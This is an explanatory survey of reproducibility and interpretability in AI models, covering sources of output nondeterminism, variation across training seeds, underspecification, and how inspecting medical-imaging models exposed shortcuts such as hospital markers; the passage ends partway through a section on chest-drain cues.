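# Understanding how complex AI models work as a route to reproducibility and interpretability

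## What do reproducibility and interpretability mean for AI models?

A result is reproducible, roughly, if someone who repeats the work gets the same result. A model is interpretable to the degree that people can understand how it produces its outputs. Both are hard to achieve with modern AI models. A team can build two models the same way, find that they behave differently, and be unable to explain how either works.

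Research into why AI models behave as they do could arguably help with both reproducibility and interpretability. Judging that claim requires defining the two terms, because each has several meanings that are easy to confuse.

### Networks and training runs

A neural network is a program that turns numbers into other numbers through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each input by a weight, which is the strength of that connection, then adds up the products and passes on a result. For example, a neuron might have two inputs, each either 0 or 1, and a weight of 1 on both. If it outputs 1 only when the total reaches a threshold of 2, it computes the logical "and". With a threshold of 1, it computes "or". Anyone can tell what this neuron does from its weights and threshold. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts worked with small networks of this kind in the 1940s and set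 every connection by hand. *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) recounts that their weights were interpretable and that the field later gave up this interpretability in exchange for performance.

A training program, not a person, sets the weights of a large modern network. It shows the network an example, measures the error in the output, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that shrinks the error, repeating this over billions or trillions of examples. A training run is one complete fitting of the weights to data, from a starting point to a finished model. Engineers choose the data, the layout of the network and the rule for adjusting weights, but they do not choose what the network ends up computing, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out at the start of its survey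 of the field.

Training also involves chance, because the weights usually start at random values and the examples arrive in a shuffled order. The computer derives such choices from a single number called the random seed. Two runs with the same seed start with the same weights and use the examples in the same order, but changing the seed changes both.

A model's weights stay fixed after training. The numbers that flow through the network each time the model runs are called activations, and they depend on the input.

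### Inside a transformer

Most leading general-purpose models are transformers. A transformer that works with text cuts it into short pieces and keeps a long list of numbers for each piece. Every layer reads from this list and adds something to it. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. After two layers it holds:

starting numbers + attention 1 + MLP 1 + attention 2 + MLP 2

The attention terms come from attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. This lets the model use a name near the beginning of a sentence when it processes a pronoun near the end. The other terms come from multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), blocks of neurons that process each position separately. Because the stream is a sum of these terms, researchers can split it into the contributions of individual parts.

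Researchers would like to give each neuron a meaning, but a single neuron often responds to several seemingly unrelated things. Many researchers therefore look for features instead. A feature is a pattern of activations, usually a direction, that researchers take to represent one property of the input, such as "this text is in French". This interpretation makes a feature partly a hypothesis about the model. According to one popular account, the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, which would explain why single neurons respond to unrelated things.

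Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites the first network's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They train it to reconstruct the activations closely while using as few dictionary entries as possible at a time. An SAE has its own training run and random seed, so questions about whether training a model twice gives the same result also apply to the SAE.

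Researchers usually compare two features by the cosine similarity of their directions. To compute it, they multiply the two lists of numbers entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the product of the lists' lengths. A score of 1 means the same direction, 0 means the directions are at right angles, and −1 means opposite directions. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) each have length 5, because 3² + 4² = 5², and their products add up to 12 + 12 = 24. Their cosine similarity is 24/25, or 0.96, so they point in nearly the same direction. The pair (3, 4) and (4, −3) scores 0 because the products, 12 and −12, cancel. The comparison makes sense only if both lists use the same coordinates. Two SAEs trained on the same layer of the same model share coordinates, but two separately trained models generally do not, so researchers have to align the models' coordinates first or compare the features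 in some other way.

Features describe what a network represents. A circuit is a subset of the network's parts and connections that researchers say carries out a particular behaviour. The standard example involves two attention heads. Suppose a text has mentioned "Marie Curie" and now reaches "Marie" again. The first head has recorded, at each position, the word immediately before it. The second head, called an induction head, searches for a position whose preceding word was "Marie", finds "Curie" there, and raises the probability of "Curie" as the next word. Research that explains a model's behaviour by its internal computations, as in this example, is called mechanistic interpretability.

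### Three senses of reproducibility

Researchers define reproducibility and related terms in conflicting ways. *AI-Assisted Computational Reproducibility on the FABRIC Testbed* (2026) summarizes three terms from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). Repeatability means the same team with the same setup, reproducibility means a different team with the same setup, and replicability means a different team with a different setup. In the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), reproducing a study means getting consistent results from the original data and code, while replicating it means answering the same question with new data. Other authors reverse these two meanings or make no distinction between the words. Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar (2024), in *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?*, cite a review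 that found 34 definitions and interpretations of these and related terms.

These schemes classify studies mainly by who repeats the work and with what materials. For a trained model, it is more useful to ask whether the repeat keeps the same finished model, the same training recipe, or only the same research question.

Output repeatability means that the same finished model gives the same output whenever it receives the same input. Chatbots often lack it by design because the software picks each next word partly at random, though an engineer can switch off most of that randomness. With commercial services, the company may also change the model between studies. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) lists such changes among the reasons a rerun of a study may fit neither the ACM's definition of "reproducibility" nor its definition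 of "replicability".

Retraining reproducibility means that training a new model from scratch with the same recipe produces the same behaviour. *A Configuration-First Framework for Reproducible, Low-Code Machine Learning* (2025) distinguishes whether a run repeats exactly under fixed conditions from how much results vary across runs. Exact repetition depends mostly on software and hardware. Variation across runs with different seeds is more interesting, because a seed carries no information about the task. If a behaviour appears with one seed but not another, the recipe did not determine it, which is called underspecification.

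Theorists have a formal relative of this idea. In the definition that *Approximate Replicability in Learning* (2025) starts from, a learning procedure A is replicable if

Pr[A(S, r) = A(S′, r)] ≥ 1 − ρ

where S and S′ are two fresh samples from the same population, r is a shared random seed and ρ is a small allowance for failure. Note that the seed stays the same and the data change, the reverse of the usual experiment with seeds. The paper calls this requirement powerful but highly restrictive, and proposes weaker versions. Practitioners face the same choice when they retrain a model: they have to say how close is close enough.

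A finding is replicated when other researchers, data or models support the same conclusion about the same question. Suppose a team reports that models of some type make fewer errors when their training data include more dialogue. A second team could train different models, get different numbers throughout, and still replicate the finding. Replication is therefore a looser requirement than identical output, as *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) observes. It is harder to meet in another way, since the conclusion has to hold when the experiment is deliberately changed. Desai and colleagues rank replication above rerunning the original code because passing this test makes a conclusion more trustworthy. Sharing code makes an experiment easier to repeat, but rerunning the code also repeats any mistakes in it.

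Many reproducibility problems in practice are mundane. Hrckova, Renoux and colleagues (2024), in *AI Research is not Magic, it has to be Reproducible and Responsible*, surveyed 28 doctoral students in Europe, who complained of missing or inaccurate settings and of code that differed from the published paper. Better records of how a model was trained would fix these problems, and keeping them doesn't require understanding how the model works internally.

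### Interpretability and transparency

Good records are a form of transparency, which people often confuse with interpretability. Transparency is the availability of information about a model, including its weights, data, code and workings. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes institutional transparency, which concerns what organisations disclose, from interpretability, which concerns how far humans can understand a model's inner workings. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a text from the US standards agency NIST that is now under revision, also separates the two, but it distinguishes "explainability" from "interpretability" as well. In its terms, transparency concerns what happened in a system, explainability concerns how the system reached a decision, and interpretability concerns why it did so and what the output means to the user. Much of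 mechanistic interpretability would fall under NIST's "explainability", but AI safety researchers usually use "interpretability" for both of these concepts.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point out that researchers can record every weight, activation and error value in a training run, and conclude that the obstacle to a theory is complexity rather than opacity. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, would call the same network opaque, because they define opacity as a lack of knowledge about the patterns that underlie a system's behaviour and matter to the person asking. The disagreement is mostly about what "opaque" means, since both papers accept that someone can have all these values without understanding them.

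A model can also be reproducible without being interpretable. If someone downloads the weights of a large language model, sets the software to always choose the likeliest next word, and runs it under fixed conditions that rule out small differences in arithmetic, it will give the same answer to the same question every time. This output repeatability does not explain why the model gives that answer.

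K-means, a simple method for sorting data points into groups, is an example of the opposite case: it is easy to understand but can give different answers on the same data. The user picks the number of groups. The program picks a starting centre for each, assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. If the data points are the four corners of a square and the user asks for two groups, starting the centres at the two bottom corners splits the square into left and right. Starting them at the two left corners splits it into top and bottom. The two answers are equally good and equally easy to read, and only the starting centres determine which one the program gives. *A K-Means, Ward and DBSCAN repeatability study* (2025) names K-means as the only algorithm its authors knew to have a repeatability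 problem in the popular scikit-learn software library.

### A hypothesis about both aims

Neither reproducibility nor interpretability guarantees the other, but knowledge of mechanisms and their causes may link them. If researchers know which mechanism inside a model produces a behaviour, and what makes that mechanism form during training, they should be able to explain the behaviour. They should also be able to predict whether it will recur in the next training run, or change the training recipe to reproduce or prevent it.

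Kästner and Crook give an example of what knowledge of a mechanism alone can achieve. CLIP is an image model that learned to predict which text accompanied a picture on the internet. It could classify an apple as a phone if the apple had a paper label reading "phone" stuck to it. Ordinary testing had not led anyone to expect this error, and identifying the label as the influential part of the picture does not explain why it outweighed the fruit. Researchers then found neurons in CLIP that respond both to images and to text, which made the error easy to explain and predict. But this finding concerns one trained model, and does not establish whether a second CLIP, trained from another seed, would contain such neurons.

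For that, researchers have to ask why the model developed the behaviour. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that a science of AI should centre on this question. They propose measuring its progress by three increasingly difficult abilities: predicting a property of a model before its training run ends, intervening during the run, and designing a run that reliably produces the property. There is at least one engineering precedent for using an understanding of models to design them. According to *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026), work on induction heads showed what an older family of networks lacked and directly influenced the design of a newer one, Mamba.

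The hypothesis allows for reproducibility without understanding. Biderman and colleagues grant that someone could predict a property by fitting a curve to past runs, or produce it by trying enough training recipes, without knowing why either works. Understanding also does not guarantee control. Barez and colleagues warn that researchers can identify a mechanism, confirm by experiment that it matters, and still fail to steer the behaviour reliably. They also note that two models with identical outputs may compute them in radically different ways. If that is common, a mechanism found in one model may be a poor guide to another, however well researchers understand it.

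Interpretability depends on reproducibility when a claim about one model is meant to explain others. Biderman and colleagues give the example "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects". If another training run produces a model with the same skill but no such neuron, the claim may still be true of the first model, but it explains little about how models of this kind acquire the skill, because the neuron is an accident of one run. Biderman and colleagues think the remedy is to describe mechanisms at a level that stays the same across runs, which assumes that such a level exists. Some researchers expect one because of the universality hypothesis, which holds that separately trained networks learn the same features and circuits. This hypothesis should be tested rather than assumed.

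An explanation that fails to replicate can still be useful. The National Academies stress that a failed replication sometimes uncovers an unknown source of variation. If two models turned out to use different mechanisms for the same skill, researchers would learn something about training. But they would need a second model, or at least a second analysis, to discover the difference. An explanation that nobody can replicate on any other run, data or model gives no basis for predictions beyond the original case.

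Several technical programmes with different starting points bear on the hypothesis. Simon and colleagues propose a mathematical theory of training, which they call learning mechanics. They compare it to physics and compare mechanistic interpretability to biology. Statistical tests of explanations rely on null controls, in which researchers run the same analysis on a system known to lack the proposed mechanism, such as a network with random weights.

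| Programme | What researchers study | Aim it serves first |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Directions in a model's activations that may stand for properties of the input | Interpretability |
| Circuits | Connected parts of a network that may carry out a behaviour | Interpretability |
| Statistical testing of explanations | Whether an explanation beats null controls and holds up on new data, seeds and models | Replication of findings |
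| Training dynamics | How weights, internal structure and behaviour change during a training run | Retraining reproducibility |
| Learning mechanics | Mathematical laws that predict broad features of training and its results | Retraining reproducibility |
| Models designed to be understood | Networks with built-in limits, such as few active connections, that make their workings easier to read | Interpretability |

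## Why does the same model or training recipe give different results?

Some of the variation is deliberate, because chatbot software picks each token (a short piece of text) partly at random, based on the probabilities that the model gives to every possible next token. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the software favours the most likely tokens. At temperature zero, it always picks the most likely one, which engineers call greedy decoding. At higher temperatures, an engineer can fix the random seed so that the software repeats the same random choices.

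Users of commercial models cannot always turn the randomness off. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which gave language models a graduate economics exam, reports that OpenAI's o-series and GPT-5 models do not support the temperature setting, and that DeepSeek's reasoning model accepts the setting but ignores it. The service that passed the requests to OpenAI gave no error message. A researcher can therefore ask for temperature zero and get randomly drawn answers without knowing it.

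Even with greedy decoding, the same input often gives different outputs because of the way computers add numbers.

### Rounding and the order of additions

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each operation. In double precision, which keeps about 16 significant digits,

(1 + 10¹⁷) − 10¹⁷ = 0, but 1 + (10¹⁷ − 10¹⁷) = 1.

In the first sum, the 1 is too small to change 10¹⁷, so it is lost to rounding. In the second, the two large numbers cancel before the 1 is added. Language models usually run in much less precise formats. In BF16, a common 16-bit format, 1.00012 rounds to exactly 1.

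A graphics processor (GPU) speeds up a long sum by splitting it among its cores, which changes the order of the additions. The numbers 1, 10¹⁷, −10¹⁷ and 1 add up to 2, but rounding changes the result. One core adding from left to right gets 1. If two cores each add half of the list, they get 10¹⁷ and −10¹⁷, which combine to 0.

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traced the variation in language models' outputs to the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. It showed that the common explanation, that GPU cores finish in an unpredictable order, is mostly wrong for language models. The lab's engineers ran the same matrix multiplication on a GPU 1,000 times and got identical bits each time. A large batch provides enough work for every core to compute whole sums, but a small one would leave some cores idle, so the software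 splits individual sums among them. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment, so their traffic can change the rounding in the calculations behind one user's answer.

These rounding errors usually don't change which token is most likely, but they can when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model assigned "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run, the probabilities were 46.64% and 46.65%, so greedy decoding chose "have" instead. Each new token depends on the ones before it, so the two runs continue from different text after that point.

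In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran the same requests through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-weight model, first one at a time and then on a busy server, and measured how soon the outputs diverged. Typically, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference. After that, most outputs had almost no further run of matching tokens.

### How large the effect is, and what repairs cost

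Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, through Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

The fix was to rewrite the GPU's small programs, called kernels, so that they add the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. With these batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the model ran more slowly. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds instead of 26.

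Yuan and colleagues varied the hardware as well. They ran four models of 7 to 8 billion weights with greedy decoding on 12 set-ups, combining two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. The worst case was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that writes out long reasoning. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the set-ups, and the length of its answer to a given problem typically varied by about 9,000 tokens. AIME has only 30 problems, so one changed answer moves the score by 3.3 points. On a larger mathematics test, MATH500, the standard deviation was about 1 point, although the text of more than 90% of the answers differed between set-ups.

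One remedy is more precise arithmetic. In a 32-bit format, only 2.2% of the MATH500 answers diverged, but memory use and running time doubled. A compromise called LayerCast stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each calculation. It needed 34% less memory than the full 32-bit version, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged. Extra precision makes flipped tokens rarer but does not rule them out. Batch-invariant kernels remove the effect of batch size by adding numbers in a fixed order, but they do not guarantee the same result on a different type of GPU.

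Later work found more ways for the order of additions to change. The order can depend on how many GPUs share the model, a problem that *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) addresses with kernels that add in a fixed tree-shaped order. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) covers servers that save their calculations for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them for later prompts that begin the same way. Reuse changes how the server groups the remaining work, so answers can differ even if the server handles one request at a time. The causes seem to be finite in number, since *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports identical bits on repeated runs once the type of GPU, the software, the number format and the number of GPUs sharing the model were fixed.

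Most of the other 2026 work aims to reduce the computing overhead of the repair. SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, added batch-invariant kernels as an option in the same month that Thinking Machines Lab published them, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025).

Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's optional mode for repeatable answers could cut a server's output by 56%, even when only one of 11 simultaneous requests needed it. Their alternative generates text at full speed, recalculates recent tokens in batches of a fixed shape, and goes back to the last matching token if the two versions differ. The check slows only the requests that need repeatability. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that uses batch-invariant kernels in both training and serving, with what its developers call minimal overhead.

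Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Detent* that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that results vary because the server switches between kernels as the batch changes. Their system holds constant the few values that determine which kernel is used. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard settings, while the existing repeatable modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. It guarantees repeatable results only within one deployment, meaning the same model, hardware, software and chosen values.

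The same experiments show that average accuracy can stay nearly constant while individual answers change. Xin and colleagues gave the model Qwen3-30B-A3B 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of server load, using the standard settings. The wording changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33, yet overall accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%. This variation hardly matters when comparing average scores on a test of this size, but it matters a great deal to someone studying why the model gave a particular answer.

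Engineers did all of this by studying servers, kernels and number formats. They did not need to know what the models had learned, and the same fixes would work on a network with random weights.

### Replaying a training run

Training uses the same kind of arithmetic, so fixing the random seed does not fully determine a training run. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) removed the remaining variation from the training of a model with 1.6 billion weights. They fixed the order of every addition, made the order of the data independent of the number of machines, and calculated each random number from the seed and that number's position in the sequence. Anyone with the published data and code can replay a step of the run on an ordinary computer, even one with a different type of processor, and check that every bit matches.

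This exactness made training about five times as expensive as an optimized conventional run. Partly for that reason, the team used at most a tenth of the data used to train a comparable model, and their model scored lower on standard tests. Exact replay does let outsiders verify that the developers followed their published recipe. But replaying one run doesn't show whether a different random seed would have produced a model that behaves the same way.

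Tiny differences early in training can have large effects. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained a small image classifier 100 times for each of several sources of variation, such as the starting weights, the order of the data and the GPU's arithmetic. Every source had nearly the same effect. The models' accuracy had a standard deviation of about 0.2 percentage points, but any two models disagreed on more than 10% of the test images.

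In one experiment, researchers changed a single starting weight by the smallest amount the number format allows. After three passes through the data, the altered network was 41% accurate and the original 31%, though both ended at about 90%. Across many such runs, results differed roughly as much with this one-bit change as with any other source of variation. That would explain why the sources have similar effects, since training amplifies any small difference until its origin hardly matters.

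In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the final prediction error of language models varied by a similar amount whether the starting weights, the data order, or both changed between runs. The standard deviations were 0.0076 for starting weights alone, 0.0072 for data order alone, and 0.0082 for both. With five models in each group, these differences are too small to show that one change causes more variation than another.

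### Fifty runs of the same recipes

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed public evidence on retraining language models. It adds 45 training runs to five existing ones from Pythia, a family of open models built for research, for a total of ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Runs of the same size used the same settings and source text and differed only in the seed.

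Much of the outcome was stable. Models of the same size usually reached similar accuracy, and they improved at similar points in training. Simple classifiers trained on the models' activations could recover information such as parts of speech about equally well from one seed to the next. (Whether the models also contain the same internal parts is a separate question.)

Their individual answers were much less stable. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

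κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when models agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than by chance. By the end of training, kappa between models trained with different seeds was about 0.5. On a test with four options, where chance agreement is about 25%, this means two models choose the same option on roughly 62% of the questions.

In two of the 50 runs, both at the largest model size, prediction error jumped suddenly during training and test scores dropped sharply. Both runs finished well below the other eight at that size. Statistics of their weights, such as average size and spread, had departed from the usual pattern long before the scores fell, but this was not a useful early warning. Reliably predicting a run's final performance required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, by which point most of the computation was done.

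In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) took five of the ten seeds at each size and compared the probabilities that the models gave every possible next token, rather than their answers. Early in training the models became more alike, because all were learning how common each token is. They then grew apart as they began to use context, even though each was still getting better at prediction. Later the larger models slowly became more similar again, while the smallest models ended about as far apart as they had begun. Predictions varied least between seeds for common words and grammatical words such as "the", and most for rare words and content words.

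These models are tiny by current standards, and the trend with size suggests that larger ones may agree more. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) provides some evidence from a model with 3 billion weights. Three seeds gave average test scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5. The technique studied in the paper, training a model on artificial data before ordinary text, raised the average by 1.7 to 1.9 points with every seed. On a test of grammar, however, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a team that used only one seed might have concluded that the technique harms grammar or that it helps, depending on the seed.

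### Equal scores, different behaviour

A stable test score is reassuring only if the test covers the behaviour that matters. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) made this problem widely known in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training recipe underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data, meaning new examples of the same kind as the training data. The equation x + y = 10 is similarly underspecified. The pairs (5, 5) and (9, 1) both satisfy it, so checking the sum can't tell them apart, even though x − y is 0 for the first pair and 8 for the second.

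D'Amour and colleagues found that models trained by the same recipe often fail in different ways outside the laboratory. The more familiar explanation for such failures is that the training data contain a misleading pattern, but that should make all the models fail in the same way.

In one study, researchers trained the same type of image classifier 50 times, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on the standard test averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, the standard deviation was 2.4 points. A model's accuracy on the standard test barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated images.

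The researchers found similar effects in models closer to practical use. Ten versions of a system for detecting eye disease varied more on photographs from a type of camera not used in the training data than on the standard test. There was weaker evidence, which the researchers called exploratory, that versions of a system for classifying skin conditions varied more on some skin types than on others. They also trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. The versions were about equally accurate, but the correlation between their gender-occupation associations and US employment statistics ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

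All of these models predate today's large general-purpose systems, where the effects may be larger or smaller. Whatever their size, a test cannot distinguish between models on behaviour it does not measure. D'Amour and colleagues recommend further tests aimed at specific behaviours, and training methods that favour the desired ones. Both require someone to think of the relevant behaviour in advance.

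Knowing what mechanisms the models learned might help explain, for instance, why one of the 50 image classifiers copes with pixelation better than another. D'Amour and colleagues showed that the models differ, but their experiments did not identify the mechanisms responsible.

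## Can looking inside a model show why a scientific result fails to repeat?

In many sciences, researchers use a trained model as an instrument to study something else. If a team reports that a network detects pneumonia on chest X-rays, the claim is about X-rays and patients, and the network's test score is the evidence. If the score drops sharply at another hospital, the finding has failed to replicate, even if anyone can reproduce the original score on the original data.

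When a result fails to repeat, the cause is often leakage or a shortcut. Leakage occurs when information about the test answers gets into the training data, which makes the original score too high. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the answer in the original data but not elsewhere, such as a hospital's stamp in the corner of an X-ray. An ordinary test can't distinguish a model that uses the stamp from one that uses the lungs, a problem called underspecification. Researchers have exposed several shortcuts by looking inside models, but they mostly find leakage by checking data and code.

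### Leakage

If a hospital supplies ten MRI slices per patient and software splits the slices at random into a training set and a test set, most patients will have slices in both. A network can then do well on the test by recognising a patient's anatomy instead of the disease. *Code-Free Automated Machine-Learning (AutoML) Classification of Curated MRI Images*, an October 2026 study of rare neurological diseases, reports a perfect score on its internal test and advises caution about it. The researchers had removed exact duplicate files, but without patient identifiers they couldn't check whether the same patient appeared in both sets.

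*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) found reports of leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. Their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 30 fields and 648 papers by its latest update, in May 2024. Their AI Snake Oil newsletter post *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* suggests that this is a vast underestimate, because researchers who look for leakage systematically often find it in most of the studies they sample. One review of legal research found problems in 156 of 171 papers. But the reviewed papers aren't a representative sample of science, so the list can't give an overall error rate. Most of the affected fields are medical, possibly because medical researchers check each other's work more carefully.

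Kapoor and Narayanan also reviewed the code behind four prominent papers on predicting civil wars. All four had reported that complex models beat logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Three used data whose missing values had been filled in using the training and test data together, which can carry information from one set into the other. The fourth used variables that were stand-ins for the outcome. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected these errors, the complex models did not perform meaningfully better than logistic regression.

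Kapoor and Narayanan count such errors as failures of reproducibility, even if the original code still gives the same scores. Inspecting the models might have exposed the stand-in variables, because a model would probably rely on them heavily. Inspection seems less likely to have exposed the faulty filling-in of missing values, which happened before training.

### A pneumonia detector that recognised hospitals

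The best-known cases in which inspecting a model exposed a shortcut date from 2018 and 2020 and involve convolutional networks, an older type of image model.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained a model on X-rays from the first two and tested it on new X-rays from all three. They measured its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The model scored 0.931 on X-rays from the training hospitals and 0.815 on those from Indiana. The Indiana figure is imprecise because it is based on only 39 cases of pneumonia.

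One clue was visible without looking inside the model. It scored 0.931 on X-rays from the two training hospitals together, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's alone and 0.733 on the NIH's. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH's, so recognising the hospital greatly helped in predicting pneumonia. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray as more likely to show pneumonia than every NIH one, without looking at any lungs, would have scored 0.861 on the combined set.

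To test whether a network could recognise the hospital, the researchers trained a second one to do only that. It correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of X-rays from both training hospitals. They then divided the image into a grid of 49 regions and calculated how strongly each region indicated a particular hospital. In a sample of NIH X-rays, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty. The corners were especially informative because technicians place a metal token there to mark the patient's left or right side.

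The heatmaps came from the other network, so they showed that the cue was available but not that the pneumonia model used it. Changing the training data gave stronger evidence. Zech and colleagues assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Each set had the same overall rate of pneumonia, 5%, but the cases were split differently between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUC at training hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
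|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

With equal rates, the gap between the training hospitals and Indiana almost disappeared. This is good evidence that the models were using the hospital as a shortcut, but it doesn't show that they relied on the metal token in particular. Removing the tokens might have changed little, because much of the rest of the image also revealed which hospital it came from.

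### COVID-19 detectors and the markers on the film

Early in the pandemic, many teams published networks that appeared to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee investigated what such networks learn in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020). They had to build their own networks because the original teams had published training recipes instead of trained models. They trained and audited hundreds of models to allow for variation between training runs, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*.

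The usual training data combined positive X-rays from scientific papers and websites with negative ones from a single US hospital, so any consistent difference between the two sources predicted the diagnosis. DeGrave and colleagues also trained networks on a second dataset, from one region of Spain, where they expected fewer shortcuts. Networks trained on either dataset reached an AUC above 0.99 on new X-rays from the same sources, but only 0.70 to 0.76 on X-rays from the other dataset.

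The researchers made saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel changes a network's output compared with a set of reference images. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the edges of the image and the left and right markers, whose style differed between sources. The researchers also trained another pair of networks to redraw negative X-rays to resemble positive ones, and the reverse. The redrawn images had changes in the lungs that match real signs of COVID-19, along with altered markers and borders. When the researchers gave these images to the original classifiers, the predictions reliably switched.

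They then edited images by hand to test the suspected cues. Putting the marker from a positive X-ray on a negative one raised the network's estimated odds of COVID-19 from about one in a million to about even. As a control, they swapped random patches of the same size 1,000 times, and only four of these had a larger effect. The network still rated the positive X-ray as clearly positive after it received the negative marker, so the marker was not the only cue. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image also raised the estimated odds.

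Testing at a new hospital can miss a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and the direction in which the X-ray beam had passed through the body, at hospitals they had not trained on. If such a cue is related to the diagnosis at both hospitals, a model can rely on it and show no drop in performance. A drop at a new site is also ambiguous, because the patients or the definition of the disease may differ. The researchers tried to rule out a difference in definition by counting a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the gap in performance remained.

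### Finding a cue and showing that it matters

Current models give researchers more to inspect, but finding information in a model still doesn't show that the model uses it. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) warns that a model's activations can contain information about the hospital or scanner even when its predictions don't rely on it. To test for reliance, researchers have to change the hospital or scanner cue while keeping the clinical content the same.

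*Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (Muhumuza and Kalenzi, 2026) illustrates how difficult this can be. Muhumuza and Kalenzi studied a transformer trained on ordinary photographs and found an attention head that often focused on text in the corner of chest X-rays. On 123 of 200 images, it put more than twice as much attention on the top-left corner as on the centre. When they painted over the text with realistic tissue, the head's attention to the lungs rose by an average of 52% in those images and hardly changed in the rest, which shows that the text affects this head.

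They then removed the head from a version of the model trained to diagnose X-rays. The diagnosis changed for 4.9% of the images on which the head had focused on the corner and 5.2% of the others. Removing three suspicious heads at once changed the diagnosis for 9.8% and 11.7%, respectively. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that other parts of the network carry the same information. That is possible, but the result would look the same if the classifier didn't use the text. Painting over the text and checking whether the diagnosis changes would test this more directly, but their painting experiment measured only attention.

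Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), at the company Goodfire, went further in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* by training a model to detect collapsed lungs without relying on a suspected cue, the chest drain. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray, so a network may learn to detect the treatment. It could then miss the untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. Hospitals everywhere use drains, so a test at a new hospital might not reveal the problem.

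The researchers built a training set in which every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain and no other patient did. They trained a simple classifier on the activations of an existing X-ray model and tested it on four groups, covering every combination of collapsed lung and drain. The classifier's accuracy in the worst group was 33.3%, compared with 56.0% for one trained on balanced data.

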